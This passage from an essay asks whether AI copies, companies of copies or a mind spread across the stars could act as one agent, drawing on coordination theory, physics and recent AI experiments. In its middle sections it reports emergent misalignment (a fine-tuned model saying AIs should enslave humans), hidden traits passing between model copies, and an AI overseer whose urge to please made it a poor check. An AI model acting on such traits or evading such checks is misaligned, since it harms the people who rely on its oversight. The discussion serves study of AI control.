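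The reply also changes what Dai is defending. In a company of nearly independent divisions, the divisions share aims, but most information and decisions are scattered, as in a market. Such a company would avoid the losses from bargaining and lobbying, but apart from its shared aims it would not be much of a single mind.

By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that agency problems harm human companies much more than the problems he had raised. His main reason was a list of company inefficiencies that Dai had found, nearly all of which seemed to involve conflicting values. Neither measured the harm. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had told him that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what the other obstacles were but got no answer. Team theory suggests several, including the time needed to combine reports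 and the effort of reading them.

### Do copies keep the same aims?

Dai's argument requires the copies to want the same thing, and identical values don't guarantee this. Two copies of an ambitious manager may both want to run the company, and only one of them can. Copies are sure to agree only if they care about something outside themselves, such as the owner's profits. Shulman notes that even a selfish person might want to change their values before being copied, since someone who cared equally about two future copies would prefer them to care about each other.

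Experiments show that copies of one AI model don't automatically cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had twelve copies of a model play a game in which each could give away some of its points and the recipient would get twice as many. The most successful copies passed their strategies on to the next generation. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while copies of GPT-4o did not. Each copy was playing for its own score, as were the agents that Jha and colleagues rewarded separately, which stopped sharing numbers with their teammates.

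Copies may also behave differently when they know who they are dealing with. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which everyone gains if all the players contribute to a common pot, but each can do better by holding back. They told some models they were playing with another AI agent and others that they were playing with themselves. Telling models they were playing with themselves changed how much they cooperated, but didn't always increase it. These were simple games with models from 2024 and 2025, and neither experiment asked the copies to serve a common owner.

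Anthropic came closer to the imagined company when it let AI agents run a small shop in its offices. *Project Vend: Phase Two* (2025) describes how an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash managed the AI shopkeeper, Claudius. Both were versions of Claude. Claudius often wanted to be generous to customers, and Seymour approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". They had little conflict, but they seem to have shared a weakness for pleasing people, and these correlated errors made Seymour a poor check on Claudius.

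Copies that start with the same aims might also diverge as they do different work. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues tracked changes inside three open models during long conversations. The models stayed close to their usual helpful character when discussing programming, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. A copy that comforted upset customers might therefore change more than one that maintained the website. These changes needn't last, because each new conversation starts from the same model.

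Training can have more permanent effects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. Few companies would deliberately train their programmers to write unsafe code, but the experiment shows that training for a narrow job can change much more than a model's skills. This weakens Dai's suggestion that AGI copies could specialise and probably keep the same values.

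To counter drift, Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from a saved state whose loyalty the company has tested. The fresh copy would also lack whatever its predecessor had learned on the job. If a copy needs two hours to learn about its customers, this learning takes up a quarter of its running time if it is replaced every eight hours, but only 5% if it is replaced every 40 hours. The company could instead save a new state after the copy had learned about its customers, as Shulman also suggests, but it would then have to test that state in case the copy's aims had changed too.

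Pooling what the copies learn could also spread unwanted traits among them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were not copies of the same original. In Patel's company, where a central model constantly learns from copies of itself, one copy's altered aims could spread to the rest through data that looked harmless. The copies might then agree with each other perfectly but no longer share the owner's aims.

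## A mind spread across planets and stars

Copies of an AI in one company could send each other messages within a fraction of a second. Messages between the parts of a mind as large as a spacefaring civilisation would take much longer, even if the parts had identical aims and unlimited equipment, because nothing travels faster than light.

### Faster thought, longer waits

The table shows how long a one-way message takes at the speed of light, and how long that would feel to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

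| Distance | One-way delay | How long it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth | 42 milliseconds | 7 minutes |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 3 weeks |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 5 months |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 42,000 years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

Getting a reply takes twice as long as sending a one-way message. Two people on opposite sides of the Earth can talk almost normally, but to two parts of the fast mind, the wait for an answer would feel like 14 minutes. They could think a lot in that time, perhaps enough to make the question out of date. Speeding up a mind therefore shrinks the region it can keep in close touch with.

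### Computers the size of planets

Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, studied this problem in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999). He compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes to complete a step. If the system has length *L*, its signals travel at speed *v* and a step takes time *t*, the ratio is

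$$S = \frac{L}{vt}$$

A human brain is about 10 centimetres long and its signals travel at up to about 100 metres per second, so a signal can cross it in about a millisecond. A neuron's step also takes about a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. When *S* is far above 1, each part takes many steps before a signal from the others can reach it.

Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 km across, more than twice the width of the Earth, before signal delays began to slow it down. To stretch from Earth to Mars at its farthest, it would have to run about 13,000 times slower, so a day's worth of thought would take 36 years.

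He suggests that a larger mind could avoid this by working in layers, as people do. Low-level parts of the brain handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower, higher-level parts step in when necessary. People still feel unified, partly because they take credit for actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. With more layers, a mind could be much larger and still feel unified at the top. But the top layer would still receive information late, and the lower layers would still have to act without its input.

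Making the mind more compact would shorten the delays, but then it would have trouble getting rid of heat. If a sphere doubles in radius, it has eight times the volume to produce heat and only four times the surface to radiate it. If each cubic metre produces *P* watts and the material can withstand a temperature *T*, the largest radius is

$$r = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where *σ* is a physical constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C) and one watt per cubic metre, the limit is 170 km. If the material produced as much heat as brain tissue, the limit would be 12 metres. Cooling pipes and radiators would allow a larger machine, but the pipes would take up space and push its processors further apart.

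The machine could also run more slowly. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a type of computer that could have a radius of at most 470 metres at full speed. Running it at 3% of that speed would cut its heat output per cubic metre to a thousandth and allow a radius of 470 km. The larger machine would do about 30 million times as much computing in total, but it would be less unified because it would contain about 30,000 times as many blocks too far apart to keep in step with each other.

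Gravity sets another limit. A solid diamond sphere would start to collapse at a radius of about 9,760 km. Material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross the sphere.

Sandberg sketched three designs that deal with these limits in different ways.

| Design | Form | Typical delay between parts | Steps each part takes meanwhile |
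|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | Swarm of machines around a star | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | Ball of quark matter, 100 km in radius | 0.0003 seconds | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Zeus is laid out like a brain, with processors in a layer about 1.35 km thick on the surface and connections between them filling nearly all the space inside. It stays at 4 kelvin, just above the temperature of empty space, so it can give off very little heat. This limits how much information it can erase, because erasing information always releases heat. Uranos, the swarm that collects a star's light, could erase about 30 trillion times as much per second. Sandberg therefore suggests using the swarm for processing and keeping spheres like Zeus in orbit outside it as memory. Robert Bradbury, another enthusiast for giant computers, also preferred the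 swarm. He argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) that a computer the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

Chronos is the smallest of the three and the least unified. Its parts would work so fast that only a region smaller than a proton could stay synchronised. It is also the most speculative, since nobody knows whether quark matter can form the stable structures a computer needs. But it shows that making a mind smaller doesn't unify it if its parts speed up by a larger factor than its size shrinks.

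### What the parts can settle in advance

Some joint action needs no messages. The couriers without phones could have avoided driving to the same street by dividing up the town before they left. Similarly, a mind could send probes to two stars with instructions to watch a third star in alternate years. The instructions could also depend on events that both probes will see, such as an exploding star. The probes will act together as long as they keep time and follow the same policy.

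A fixed policy fails when each part learns something different and the best response depends on what both know. Suppose two parts of a mind, one near the Sun and one at the nearest star, think of the same dangerous experiment, which the mind should try only once. Either can ask whether the other has already started, but the answer takes 8.4 years to arrive. A rule that only the part near the Sun may run such experiments would prevent duplication, but the other part may have better equipment. Deciding by majority vote, as Spanner's machines do, would not remove the wait.

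The model of two bakeries, where *q* is the overlap between the shops and *G* is what their managers gain without talking, can show how much such delays matter. Suppose that the managers do talk but their news is old, and that it still predicts a share *r* of the current variation in the other street. Their gain becomes

$$G\left(1 + r\,\frac{q^2}{1-q^2}\right)$$

When *q* was 0.9, up-to-date news multiplied the gain by more than five. But if news loses half its predictive value every year, *r* is only about 0.05 after the 4.2 years it takes to arrive from the nearest star, and exchanging messages adds just 23% to the gain. If fast minds make conditions change 10,000 times as quickly, news loses half its value in 53 minutes. Messages from Mars would still be useful, but those from the nearest star would be worthless.

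Communication delays matter much less if the parts of a mind hardly affect each other, because even perfect information about the other parts would then be of little use. Activities around different stars may often be this independent, since factories at different stars don't compete for energy. A mind spread between stars might therefore lose little by failing to coordinate, but being one mind would also have little benefit.

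### A single agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who owns what. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree.

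Bostrom's idea of an agency is very broad. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, he would count them as a singleton. He would also count a moral code that coordinated the whole society and that everyone followed because its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders. Such a singleton could extend much further than a government that had to approve every decision, because its members could carry the code with them. But it would be a single mind only in its aims, since its members would still know different things and make their own decisions.

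Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to claim resources in space, both of which come from conflicting aims. He concedes that some types of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, and that the resulting losses could be larger or smaller than the gains from better coordination. Which is larger would depend on the singleton's structure and technology, and on how serious the problems were that only a singleton could solve.

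Bostrom also warns that a singleton makes a whole civilisation depend on one decision-maker. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can leave or copy a more successful neighbour, and its rivals may overtake it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours or rivals to provide these corrections. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, and that a machine singleton might use evolutionary methods to increase its internal diversity. However, parts that develop more freely are more likely to end up with different aims.

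Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually. Part of his evidence is that human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international organisations. But messages also became much faster as societies grew. Settling other stars would reverse this, raising the delay from a fraction of a second to years.

### Parts that drift apart

Copies of an AI model can already diverge when they have different conversations or training, and parts of a mind around different stars might learn separately for thousands of years. Each part could store an exact record of the mind's original aims and use error correction to protect it from damage. That would keep their aims the same if those aims were separate from the rest of their thinking. But if each part had to interpret the aims using what it had learned, two parts with identical records might come to disagree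 about what the records meant. Stopping them from learning anything that could change their interpretation would keep them in agreement, but it could also prevent them from understanding new problems or correcting old mistakes.

Hanson thinks drift would give a central government a strong reason to forbid colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that distant colonies could not wait for central approval, and that giving them an equal say would greatly slow the government. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could also undo the government's success everywhere else. If each colony independently had a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 63% with a million colonies and more than 99.9% with ten million.

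In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson says it would be "crazy hard" to send out colonists and keep them permanently under Earth's control. He thinks an entrenched world government would more likely stop them from leaving, and he sees this as the main obstacle to settling the galaxy. One reader objected that the ban might have to last half a billion years, which is how long Hanson thinks Earth can still support advanced life. Hanson's forecast also depends on governments continuing to grow larger and stronger, which resembles Bostrom's trend towards a singleton.

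Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to let colonists leave without giving up all control. Every probe would carry a copy of a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overrule anyone in the new colony. The AI would enforce a short list of rules, such as bans on seizing other people's resources or risking the destruction of the universe. It would also stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the AI. Enforcement would be local, and colonists could otherwise govern themselves. The AIs would share a policy fixed in advance, but the colonies would not be parts of one mind.

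Changing the enforcers' rules would still require messages. If everyone in the galaxy voted on a change and officials counted the votes at the galaxy's centre, ballots from the edge would take about 50,000 years to arrive, and the result would take as long to return. Forethought also wants the enforcers to warn each other about newly discovered ways of destroying the universe. But one of its examples, a change in empty space that destroys all particles, would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it.

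Forethought admits that the plan could lock in bad rules for a very long time and would need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site. Identical enforcers might also share a bug. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each of ten designs independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be nearly 10%, and a single rogue colony might be enough to cause a disaster. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow job.

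### City-states and empires

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that advanced civilisations would mostly stay compact. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with a "city-state", which concentrates on making good use of the resources of its home planetary system and perhaps a few nearby ones. Beyond some critical size, he says, delay, limited bandwidth and noise would make a civilisation less efficient. He doesn't calculate that size, but Sandberg's figures suggest it could be smaller than a planet for a fast mind.

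Most of Ćirković's case against expansion concerns its motives and drawbacks. He thinks people expand because natural selection gave them a drive to compete and have children, which machine civilisations would not need. Such civilisations could also get far more energy at home. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, while the gravity of the dense remnant it leaves behind could supply at least ten times as much. Travel between stars would still take a lot of resources, and the forces that conquered colonies could be turned against the civilisation's own citizens.

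Ćirković also points out that nobody has seen a galactic empire. Rocky planets in our galaxy are typically about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, so other civilisations should have had plenty of time to build one. An efficient city-state would waste little energy and be hard to see from far away. But we would see the same empty sky if there were no other civilisations, and he accepts that this argument isn't conclusive by itself.

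*Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) suggests a reply to the argument about motives, because it argues that selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. Even if 999 civilisations in a thousand stay at home, the one that expands will settle the remaining stars, and its colonies will send out more colonists. This kind of selection requires only probes that make more probes, not genes or a love of children. Ćirković considers the possibility that efficient city-states would restrain would-be empires, but they would have to succeed every time.

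Hanson's expanding civilisations need not be single minds, however. According to Foresight Institute's notes on one of his talks, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, someone asked whether the speed of light would limit a civilisation's reach. The answer was that his model makes no assumptions about coherence or governance, and that a "civilisation" in it just starts in one place and spreads. Hanson and Ćirković disagree about whether anyone will fill the galaxy, but neither gives much reason to expect one mind to do it.

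Ćirković supports some settlement of space, and later defended it in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, who had argued that colonies would diverge and fight. An article in Nautilus makes a similar case against colonisation, comparing a cosmic government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. Ćirković answers that message delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. He expects serious trouble only when messages take thousands of years.

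Ancient governments managed with slow messages. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that early societies relied on runners to carry laws and warnings. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford favours a federal system for space, which could leave urgent decisions to local governments. But Ćirković's comparison works only for minds that think at roughly human speed. To a mind 10,000 times as fast, a message from Mars at its farthest would seem to take longer than the two months a Roman governor might wait for instructions, and one from the nearest star would seem to take several times as long as recorded history.
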